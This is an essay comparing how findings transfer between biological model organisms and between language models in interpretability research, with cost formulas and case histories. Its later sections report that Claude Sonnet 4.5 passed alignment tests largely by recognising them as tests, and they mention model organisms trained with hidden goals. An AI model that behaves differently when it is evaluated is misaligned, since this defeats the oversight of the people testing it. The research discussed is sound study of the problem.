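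His main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds that spoil food. It causes cancer in rats, but studies had not found that it does in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer, and a trial would have been unethical. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* recounts how researchers worked out which rodent was the better guide to humans. The first stage of metabolism was similar in all three species. At the next stage, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, but rats and humans did not. In rat livers, the remaining poison attached to DNA and caused a particular kind of mutation, which researchers also saw in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that humans resemble rats in this respect, although nobody had followed the process from poison to tumour in a person.

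Checking the stages close to the outcome saves work because an early difference matters only if it changes something later. If aflatoxin can cause cancer only by damaging DNA, then DNA damage is what Steel calls a bottleneck, and finding that damage in human cells shows that the earlier stages worked well enough.

In *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (2013), Howick, Glasziou and Aronson object that these comparisons needed studies of human material, which made the rats redundant. They also complain that one of the human studies used only blood samples and did not measure cancer. But if the samples could not show whether the damage leads to cancer, researchers still needed the rats for that. The human studies replaced part of the rat work, and the circle is a serious problem only when they have to replace all of it.

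Howick and colleagues make a better objection, that researchers may choose the wrong bottleneck or miss a route around it. Doctors expected drugs that suppress extra heartbeats to prevent sudden deaths after a heart attack, but two of these drugs set off a harmful mechanism that nobody suspected. In a trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those taking either drug died of cardiac arrest or a disturbed heart rhythm, compared with 1.2% of those taking a placebo.

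*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* replies that this danger is greatest for effects on the whole body and smaller for simpler claims, such as whether a drug binds to its target. It also describes how repeating an experiment in species that differ from one another can increase confidence that a finding applies to humans, without examining humans first. Eating cholesterol damaged the arteries of rabbits and several other species, which gave researchers reason to expect the same in humans before they understood the mechanism. Rats and dogs were exceptions, and explaining such exceptions can show what to look for in humans.

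Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, points out that Steel's method can show that a cause has its effect in the target, but that several different mechanisms could produce that effect. This matters more for networks than for medicine, because an interpretability researcher usually wants to know the mechanism, while someone in medicine may only want to know whether aflatoxin is dangerous.

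### The circle in a new language model

Suppose researchers know the induction circuit in Pythia and want to know whether a new transformer has it. They would expect the heads to be in different layers, and perhaps to differ in number, but they need not trace everything the model does with repeated text. They could make a shorter check:

1. Give the model random sequences of tokens, each repeated once, and find the heads that attend most to the token that followed the current one last time.
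2. Disable those heads and see whether the model can still complete the repeats. Disable the same number of other heads for comparison.

The induction heads are the likely bottleneck. If completion fails only when the researchers disable them, some earlier part of the model must have supplied the information that determines where those heads attend. The researchers can stop after this test if they only want to know which heads complete repeated text.

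However, as Russo's point implies, they have not shown that the earlier part is a head that looks one token back, as in Pythia. To claim the same circuit, they would also have to disable the candidates for that role and see whether the induction heads stop attending to their target. The check can also fail in a model that does use induction. Other heads may take over when the usual ones are disabled, or the model may do badly on random sequences but still use induction on ordinary sentences, as Pythia-160M seems to.

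Khosrowi points out that in the aflatoxin case people had already been exposed to the poison, so there were human data to examine. But nobody can observe how a village uses mosquito nets before it has any, and handing them out to see means running the experiment that the earlier study was supposed to replace. For networks, the circle mostly limits how much work researchers can save, because those who have a model's weights can run almost any experiment on it without relying on earlier findings. Outsiders studying a model with private weights are closer to the position of the doctors.

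More general checks are also partly circular. When Sun and Toneva applied their equivalence test to real language models, they relied on earlier studies of the circuit.

### A simple cost calculation

The following numbers are illustrative. Let the cost of discovering something from nothing be 1 in any system, and the cost of checking a known finding in a new system be $v$. The finding holds there with probability $p$, the transfer rate. If it doesn't, the researchers start afresh and pay 1. Each further system then costs $v+1-p$ on average, and the gain over starting afresh every time is

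$$G=\frac{1}{v+1-p}.$$

| Cost of a check ($v$) | Transfer rate ($p$) | Average cost per further system | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | About 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | About 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | About 0.9 |

A high transfer rate saves little if checking takes a lot of effort, as in the third row. In the last row $v$ is greater than $p$, so ignoring the earlier finding and starting afresh would take less effort. Reducing $v$ by 0.1 saves exactly as much as raising $p$ by 0.1. Researchers cannot do much about how alike two models are, but they can develop easier checks.

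The gain applies only to further systems, because the first has to be studied in full. With $v=0.1$ and $p=0.9$, studying two systems takes the work of 1.2 full studies instead of 2, a 1.7-fold gain. Studying ten takes the work of 2.8 instead of 10, a 3.6-fold gain.

The calculation underestimates the value of failed transfers, because a finding that does not hold exactly may still help researchers decide where to look. In the networks trained on group theory, knowing one network's circuit narrowed down what the next could contain. If such hints reduce the effort of a fresh search from 1 to 0.6, then with $v=0.1$ and $p=0.5$ a further system takes $0.1+0.5\times0.6=0.4$, and the gain rises from 1.7 to 2.5.

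Automation also affects the gain, because it can change $v$, the time a check takes relative to a discovery. Suppose a discovery takes 100 hours and a check takes 10, and nine findings in ten transfer. Each further model then takes 20 hours on average, so the gain is 5. If AI agents reduce a discovery to 10 hours but a check only to 5, each further model takes 6 hours and the gain is 1.7. Researchers work much faster, but transfer contributes less to their speed. Trott responds to the objection that automatic methods will make transfer unnecessary by arguing that researchers would still need a theory of which models are alike to make sense of the results. That is a good reason to want such a theory, but it concerns understanding more than the time research takes.

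### When the systems are replaced

Developers keep replacing their models, so findings can go out of date. Suppose that a share $p$ of the known findings still holds in each new generation of models, and that researchers add $r$ new ones. If they had $S$ findings before, they now have $pS+r$. The stock stops growing when this equals $S$, which gives

$$S=\frac{r}{1-p}.$$

The stock settles at $10r$ when $p=0.9$, but at only $2r$ when $p=0.5$. In the second case, researchers never know more about the current models than they could learn from scratch in two generations.

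This still leaves out the cost of checking the old findings. Let the budget for each generation be enough for $B$ discoveries. Checking the stock uses $vS$ of it, which leaves $r=B-vS$ for new findings. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$S=\frac{B}{v+1-p},$$

which is the budget multiplied by the gain $G$. With a budget of 10, $v=0.1$ and $p=0.9$, the stock settles at 50 findings. Half the budget then goes on checks, and the other half on five new findings to replace the five that fail. With free checks, the stock would reach 100.

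A species barely changes during a research career, so findings about it do not expire in this way. Correct findings about mouse livers from 1980 still apply to mice today. Fast-evolving microbes are an exception, since a vaccine that worked against one strain of influenza may not work against the next. A trained network is even more stable, because its weights do not change unless someone changes them. Findings about GPT-2 therefore remain true, but fewer and fewer people need them. A biologist who has confirmed a yeast finding in mice can rely on it for decades, while an interpretability researcher may have to check a finding again when the next model comes out.

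### Where the calculation is too simple

Findings differ in how durable they are, so the average survival rate can understate how many accumulate. Suppose there are $r$ new findings per generation, half with a 90% chance of surviving each generation and half with a 10% chance. The average is 50%, which would give a stock of $2r$ if it applied to every finding. But the durable half accumulates to $0.5r/0.1=5r$ and the fragile half adds about $0.6r$, so the stock settles at around $5.6r$.

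A finding that has survived once is also more likely to survive again. In this example, 90% of the findings that survive their first new generation are of the durable kind, so a surviving finding's chance of surviving the next is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$, up from 0.5. Induction heads have already been found in many models, so their record is a poor guide to how a newly discovered circuit will do. A finding that has held in several unrelated models also warrants less checking than a new one.

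Findings from two systems will sometimes agree by chance. In 1992 Gold, Manley and Ames reported that a chemical that causes tumours in one rodent species does so in another about 75% of the time. But about half of the chemicals tested caused tumours in each species, so a positive result in the first species raises the probability of tumours in the second only from about 50% to about 75%. Chance agreement is less of a problem for detailed findings, such as which attention heads in a neural network pass information to which others, because a guess would rarely be right.

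The calculation also assumes that researchers check every finding and that the check is never wrong. Let the total cost of relying on a false transfer be $L$. Skipping the check costs $(1-p)L$ on average, so checking is worthwhile when

$$L>1+\frac{v}{1-p}.$$

With $v=0.1$ and $p=0.9$, checking is worthwhile when a mistake costs more than two discoveries. At $p=0.99$, a mistake would have to cost more than 11. An unreliable check reduces the gain. At $p=0.9$, if a fifth of the false transfers pass the check and each costs as much as 10 discoveries, the average cost per further system rises from 0.2 to 0.38, and the gain drops from 5 to 2.6.

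Drug development shows how large $L$ can be. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes the trial of TGN1412, a drug that activates immune cells through a receptor called CD28. The outer part of this receptor is identical in humans and the monkeys used for safety tests. Six volunteers received one five-hundredth of the dose that had been safe in monkeys and suffered a catastrophic immune reaction. A likely reason is that the cells behind the reaction carry CD28 in humans but not in monkeys, a difference that comparing the receptor itself could not have revealed.

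Mistakes in the other direction are harder to notice. Compactin, the first of the cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins, had almost no effect on cholesterol in rats, and the company developing it nearly gave up. Rats compensate by making more of the enzyme the drug blocks, but the drug worked in dogs and monkeys. If the researchers had accepted the result in rats, they might never have learned that the drug worked in other species.

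Testing chemicals on rodents is expensive and can mislead. *Information value of the rodent bioassay* (Lave, Ennever and Rosenkranz, 1988), as cited in *Evading Causal Disanalogy*, puts the direct cost at $1 million per chemical and reports that of 20 chemicals that probably do not cause cancer in people, 19 caused it in rodents. US regulators at the time assumed that anything that causes cancer in mammals causes it in humans, so in effect they relied on rodent results without checking that they transferred to humans. *Screening Toxic Chemicals* (1988) weighs the price of a test against the cost of classifying harmless chemicals as harmful and harmful ones as harmless, and concludes that the best test may be neither the most accurate nor the cheapest.

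The same applies to neural networks. A quick look at attention patterns may be enough to decide which heads to study next, because a false match wastes only a few days. But it would be a bad basis for deciding that a monitor designed for one model will catch deception in another.

### Measured quantities and guesses

Of the quantities in these formulas, researchers have measured mainly the transfer rate, and only for particular kinds of finding:

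| Quantity | Biology | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer rate between systems | 47% for swaps of essential yeast genes with one human counterpart; about 75% for tumours between rodent species, against 50% by chance | About 1–6% for single neurons across seeds; no overall rate for circuits |
| Cost of a check relative to a discovery | Prices for some tests, but apparently no ratio | A guess |
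| Share of findings kept in the next generation | Close to 1 for most species under study | A guess |
| New findings per generation | Databases count some kinds | A guess |
| Cost of a false transfer | Known for a few failed drugs | A guess |

The values of 0.9 and 0.5 for $p$ are therefore not estimates for either field. An estimate based on published results would probably be too high, because failures are less likely to be published. LaFollette and Shanks give the example of a researcher who wants to study high blood pressure in hamsters and finds that hamsters cannot develop it. Few colleagues would be interested, so the result may never be published. A team that looks for a known circuit in a new model and finds nothing clear has a similar reason to move on without publishing.

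We lack even rough figures for how much work checking takes. *Zoom In*, for instance, does not report how long it took to look for the same features in other networks. Interpretability researchers could measure $v$ and $p$ together more easily than biologists can. One team could draw 20 published circuits at random, look for each in a newly released model, and record the hours spent and every failure. Another team, without access to the earlier papers, could study the same behaviours in the same model from scratch.

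## How much transfer has set the pace in biology and in interpretability

Biologists have sometimes found the human counterpart of a fly or worm gene within months. Three famous cases have dates precise enough to measure the gap, although its length depends a good deal on the starting date chosen.

In March 1984 William McGinnis and colleagues reported that several fly genes contain nearly the same stretch of about 180 DNA letters, now called the homeobox. Mutations in these genes put body parts in the wrong place, such as legs where the antennae should be. By October, Levine, Rubin and Tjian had reported a very similar stretch in human DNA.

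The genes for programmed cell death took longer. In 1986 Ellis and Horvitz reported that worm cells that would normally die survive if either of two genes, *ced-3* or *ced-4*, is broken. Horvitz's group did not publish the sequence of *ced-3* until 1993. The protein it encodes resembled a human enzyme called ICE, which other researchers had isolated a year earlier while studying inflammation. Xiaodong Wang's group found the human counterpart of *ced-4*, *APAF1*, only in 1997, when it purified the proteins that start the cell-death process in extracts of human cells.

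Fly embryos need a gene called *Toll* to develop a distinct back and belly. In September 1996, Lemaitre and colleagues reported that adult flies also need it to survive fungal infections. Ten months later, Medzhitov, Preston-Hurlburt and Janeway reported that a related human gene, now called TLR4, switches on immune genes.

| Finding in a fly or worm | Human counterpart | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Homeobox sequence, March 1984 | Human homeobox DNA, October 1984 | 7 months |
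| *ced-3* mutants, 1986; sequence, 1993 | ICE, known since 1992 | 7 years from the mutants, none from the sequence |
| *ced-4* mutants, 1986; sequence, 1992 | *APAF1*, 1997 | 11 years from the mutants, 5 from the sequence |
| *Toll* in immunity, September 1996 | TLR4, July 1997 | 10 months |

For *ced-3*, all of the delay came from work on the worm. Once biologists had the sequence, the comparison took hardly any time.

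### What would have happened without homology

Other research was already leading to some of these human genes. Since the 1960s, researchers had known of a mouse strain that tolerates endotoxin, a bacterial poison. Bruce Beutler's group spent about five years tracking down the responsible gene by breeding, and reported in December 1998 that it was the mouse version of TLR4, 17 months after the human gene was published. The fly work probably helped them recognise the right gene, so without homology the delay would probably have been somewhat longer than 17 months.

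The finding about the human gene *BCL2* transferred in the opposite direction, from humans to worms. Researchers found the gene in the mid-1980s at a chromosome break in a lymphoma, and by 1988 they had evidence that it keeps cells alive. Vaux and colleagues did not show until 1992 that it can also prevent cell deaths in worms. The worm's own version, *ced-9*, turned out to resemble it.

In the cell-death work, homology mostly helped explain what the human genes do. ICE was known as an inflammation enzyme before its similarity to *ced-3* suggested that enzymes of this kind kill cells. The match was slightly off, because ICE does work mainly in inflammation and its relative caspase-3 does much more of the killing. Mistaking a paralog for an ortholog can produce this kind of error, though here the match still pointed researchers to the right family.

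Homology probably saved the most time with the homeobox. The human counterparts of the fly genes that McGinnis and colleagues compared are now called HOX genes, one of many gene families with a homeobox. Researchers first traced a human malformation, a condition with extra and fused fingers, to a HOX gene in 1996. Without the fly sequence, they might not have discovered the human HOX genes until then, 12 years later than they did. It may have taken even longer, because the 1996 team had reason to suspect a HOX gene once the condition had been mapped to a region known to contain several.

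So transfer saved roughly one to twelve years or more in these cases. But they are among the best-known successes in biology, as is *cdc2*, and transfer will have saved less time for the typical gene.

### Conserved genes that hardly anyone studies

A gene can be conserved from flies to humans and still be poorly understood in both. In *Functional unknomics*, Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues (2023) describe the Unknome, a database they built to rank groups of related proteins by how little is known about them in any species. They picked 260 fly genes that have human counterparts and almost no known function, and reduced the activity of each one. About a quarter were necessary for the flies to survive, and others affected fertility, movement or resistance to stress.

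Conservation lets biologists reuse a finding, but they had nothing to transfer for these genes until somebody studied them in at least one species. A later count suggests that the gap is closing only slowly. The second version of PAN-GO, the set of human gene functions built from evolutionary trees, still has no label for 16% of protein-coding genes. Some of those genes may have no well-studied relative in any species.

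Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, asked why some human genes are studied so much more than others. They could predict how many papers had been published on a gene, and the year of the first one, from basic properties of the gene and its protein and from what was known about related genes in model organisms. Many of these properties made a gene easy to study with older methods, but ease of study is a poor guide to a gene's importance for disease. Young researchers who worked on neglected genes were also about half as likely to go on to lead a laboratory, which gave them a reason to stay with familiar ones.

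Homology therefore partly explains why research concentrates on the same genes, since a gene already understood in flies is attractive to study in humans. Research also concentrates on a few species. The Transmitter describes how powerful genetic tools drew neuroscience in the early 2000s towards mice, fruit flies and one species of worm, and warns that researchers may mistake one animal's peculiarities for general principles. In the usual laboratory fruit fly, for example, the nerve cells connected to a heat receptor called Gr28b.d seemed to serve only to avoid high temperatures. Comparisons with other fruit fly species showed that the circuit's structure and response range shift to suit the temperature each species prefers.

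### Which models researchers study

Interpretability researchers have also concentrated on a few models, for much the same reason. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), for example, covers 11 models from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that learns to imitate what one part of a network computes, instead of only rewriting its activations. All three families already had published transcoders.

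*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the main public collections of SAEs, which cover the same three model families. Three of the collections come from the companies that made the models: Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), its predecessor for the Gemma 2 models, and Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (2026). *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) uses models of up to 72 billion parameters from five families.

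| Work | Published | Models | Age of the models at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3 | 4–9 months |
| *Qwen-Scope* | May 2026 | Qwen3, Qwen3.5 | About 3–13 months |
| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* | October 2026 | Gemma 2 and 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen3 | 18–27 months |
| Armstrong and colleagues | November 2026 | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Mistral, Phi-3, Qwen2.5 | 26–31 months |

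The pattern makes sense, though it comes from only four works. Companies can build tools for their own models within months, and outsiders then use those tools for years. The lag is also greater than the models' ages suggest, because these were never the strongest models of their time. Developers of the strongest models can study them before release, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the lag mainly affects everyone else.

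### What researchers rebuild for each model

An SAE describes one place in one model, so a full set takes a lot of training. *Qwen-Scope* covers seven models with 272 layers in total. It provides two SAEs for every layer, 544 in all, and these cover only the running total that passes from layer to layer. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* still had to train more, because it needed SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3 and *Qwen-Scope* covers the base versions. It also needed SAEs for the attention and MLP outputs.

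Google DeepMind gives the clearest figures for the resources needed to build interpretability tools. Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. The ten Gemma 3 models it describes have fewer than 90 billion parameters in total, so the tools have more than ten times as many parameters as the models.

Some of this work can be avoided when one model is derived from another. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team trained its SAEs on the base models and then fine-tuned each one to fit the corresponding chat model, which is transfer by descent. Nothing in either release suggests that a dictionary for Gemma 2 was a useful starting point for Gemma 3, let alone for Qwen.

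Circuit maps take even more compute. One way to draw them relies on cross-layer transcoders, which imitate the computation of many layers together. Barez and colleagues say that training these takes thousands of GPU-hours for a 9-billion-parameter model and is out of reach for the largest current models. Google DeepMind supplied them only for its two smallest model sizes, 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

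These figures cover computing and storage, and leave out the hours people spend interpreting the results, which is the work that universality should save.

### What researchers carry over

Methods transfer most easily. *Qwen-Scope*, for example, took its rule for keeping only the strongest entries and its way of preventing entries that never switch on from earlier work on other companies' models. Hypotheses transfer too, as when researchers look for induction heads in a new model because earlier models had them.

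Reusing an experiment can take a lot of work even when its code is public. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reran a study of what determines whether GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B output a learned fact or a false statement from the prompt, then extended it to Llama 3.1 8B. The original code was scattered over several branches, and many of the scripts needed substantial changes. Loading the new model was probably easier, because the TransformerLens software library supports all three models.

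Directions are the best-tested kind of finding. Armstrong and colleagues took directions from one model and translated them into another for all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models. They did it in three steps:

1. Run both models on the same unlabelled prompts, and fit a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's.
2. Find a direction in the first model, such as the difference between its average activations for harmful and for harmless requests.
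3. Pass the direction through the map, add it to the second model's activations, and see whether the model starts refusing harmless requests.

They compared the effect with that of the second model's own refusal direction:

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{native}}-E_0}$$

$E_0$ is the refusal rate with no intervention, and the other two terms are the refusal rates with each direction added. If the model's own direction raises the refusal rate from 0 to 80% and the translated direction raises it to 40%, recovery is 50%.

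Average recovery was 54% with a map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the map's training data raised it to 102%. Random directions recovered 1% at most. Model size made little difference. A direction from a model with 1 billion parameters recovered 101% in one with 70 billion.

Their explanation is that a linear map can translate only what its training data cover. They measure coverage by a score $c$ between 0 and 1, roughly the share of the direction that lies along lines where the training activations vary. If the two models correspond linearly in that region, the angle $\theta$ between the translated direction and the model's own satisfies

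$$\sin\theta\le\kappa\sqrt{1-c^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. The ordinary questions gave $c=0.88$ for refusal, so in the best case, $\kappa=1$, the angle could be up to 28°. With harmful and harmless prompts added, $c$ rose to 0.995 and the limit fell to about 6°. This may also explain some earlier failures. A map fitted only on school mathematics problems recovered 2% of the refusal effect, which someone could easily have taken for a difference between the models.

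Armstrong and colleagues also built directions in the second model from the same prompts, to check whether translating them saves any work. They did this for refusal and for picking out correct answers on two question sets, ARC and TruthfulQA. The table gives recovery, and a negative figure means the direction did worse than the model's ordinary scoring of the answers.

| Direction and prompts used | Translated | Built in the new model, no labels | Built in the new model, with labels |
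|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, 16 of each kind | 103% | 92% | 97% |
| TruthfulQA, 10 questions | 91% | 81% | 96% |
| ARC, 10 questions | 44% | −76% | 70% |
| ARC, 200 questions | 88% | −14% | 109% |

Translating the refusal direction saves nothing, because 32 sorted prompts are enough to find it from scratch. For ARC, translation helps when there are no labels, but Armstrong and colleagues estimate that the translated direction is as useful as about 25 labelled questions, which a person could label in an afternoon.

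Directions therefore transfer well, but this hardly affects the pace of research because finding one is quick even without transfer. Transfer could save serious effort on dictionaries and circuit maps, but Armstrong and colleagues did not test those.

### Small open models as the field's yeast

If small open models are to frontier models as yeast is to humans, a good share of findings in the small ones should hold in the large ones. The refusal result is encouraging, given the seventy-fold difference in size. But a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024 differs greatly from the systems that companies now deploy, and developers deliberately train refusal into nearly all chat models.

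Some behaviours have no counterpart in small models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a position statement from December 2025, lists scheming and awareness of being tested among the behaviours that earlier models did not show. Researchers cannot study these in GPT-2, just as biologists cannot study the liver in yeast.

Researchers can get round this by deliberately training the behaviour into an open model and studying it there, much as biologists put a human gene into yeast. They call the result a model organism. Google DeepMind mentions a study that produced awareness of evaluation in an open model this way, and another in which one team gave a model a hidden goal and other teams, who did not know the goal, tried to discover it. The advantage is that somebody knows the right answer. The weakness is that a behaviour installed by fine-tuning may work differently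 from one that arises in ordinary training, just as a human protein may work differently in yeast because it has to interact with yeast proteins.

Interpretability has no count comparable to that of the 414 human genes tried in yeast. For most frontier models, only the developer could produce one.

*The Pea, the Mouse and the LLM*, a short commentary, defends work on small models against the complaint that the results may not apply to large ones. It cites Judah Folkman, who cured cancer in mice with two drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply. When asked what this meant, he said that if you were a mouse with cancer, he could probably cure you. Treatments based on the same idea did reach patients. But the best known, bevacizumab, was not one of the two drugs Folkman tested, so the example is better evidence that general principles transfer than that specific findings do.

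### Where the effort should go

Chughtai and colleagues wrote in 2023 that if universality holds, what researchers learn from small models will apply to the models people use. If it fails, researchers may still learn some general principles from small models, but they should focus on automated tools that can interpret each important model directly. Their own results favoured weak universality and did not settle which approach to take.

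Armstrong and colleagues are close to the first branch. They write that interpretability results "can be reused across models at the cost of a few unlabeled prompts", but their experiments support this only for three kinds of direction.

Barez and colleagues are more doubtful. They think the methods that give detailed understanding scale poorly, and that heavy spending on them could take resources from safeguards that work sooner. They want funding spread over several approaches. Automation does not remove the problem of transfer either. One automated approach fine-tunes a language model to describe another model's activations in words. Barez and colleagues report that this usually works better when the describing model starts as a copy of the one it describes, so the tool usually has to be remade for each model.

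Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest studying what has changed between models, much as programmers review only the lines that differ between two versions of a program. This saves work only if most of the old findings still hold, so it relies on transfer as much as the first branch does. Anthropic has used such comparisons to follow how awareness of evaluation developed during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. That was the easy case, because the versions were related by descent.

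Google DeepMind's interpretability team hopes to make progress through methods. It gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks, which it says "still feel[s] far out of reach", and now works on practical problems in current models. Its main example is again Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it could tell that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Researchers had developed this kind of steering on smaller models, and it also worked on Sonnet, though the direction had to be found in Sonnet itself.

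The same team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and concluded that it had learned much less than it could have. SAEs did not beat the simple direction in the Sonnet case. So a method can be easy to apply to every new model and still be the wrong one to spend time on. McCann predicts that methods that work on activations, such as SAEs and steering, will transfer better than those that work on weights, provided that researchers first rotate one model's activations to match the other's. Armstrong and colleagues' maps fit the first half of that prediction, but their study did not include any weight-based methods.

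In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao disagrees with the practical turn, arguing that full understanding is still worth pursuing and that researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful circuits. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both sides are partly right. The dispute is mainly about how deep an explanation needs to be, but trying to understand one network completely would be easier to justify if much of what researchers learned also applied to the next one.

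The practical position currently has better evidence, because it requires only that the method transfer, which has happened repeatedly. It would lose much of this advantage if someone showed that a dictionary or circuit map from one model could replace most of the work on an unrelated model.

### Other causes of speed

Better tools explain part of the pace in both fields. Homology searches were of little use before biologists could sequence genes cheaply, and researchers could not compare millions of features between models before they had sparse autoencoders.

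The number of researchers has also grown. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, says the field grew from a handful of people to hundreds in five years. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on practical interpretability alone.

Researchers with full access to a network's weights can record and alter every part of it, while a neuroscientist can reach only some of an animal's cells. This access would speed up work on a single model even if no finding ever transferred to another.

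The ability to copy a network exactly may matter as much to the pace of research as transfer between networks. Every laboratory that studies GPT-2 small has the identical network, so one team can build on another's results without checking whether they hold in its own copy. Biologists developed inbred mouse strains for the same purpose, but mice within a strain are only nearly identical.

We cannot yet say how much each of these causes contributed, because they grew together. Between 2023 and 2026, interpretability gained SAEs, many more people, more computing power and better open models, while researchers reused one another's methods. We also have no yearly count of findings for any one model that would show the effect of each addition.

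Biology has better records but a similar problem. One could compare human genes whose fly relatives are well studied with genes whose relatives are not, and see which group biologists understood sooner. But Stoeger and colleagues' results imply that the first group would also have attracted more papers and more funding. If biologists did understand that group sooner, the reason might be the knowledge carried over from flies, or just the extra work.
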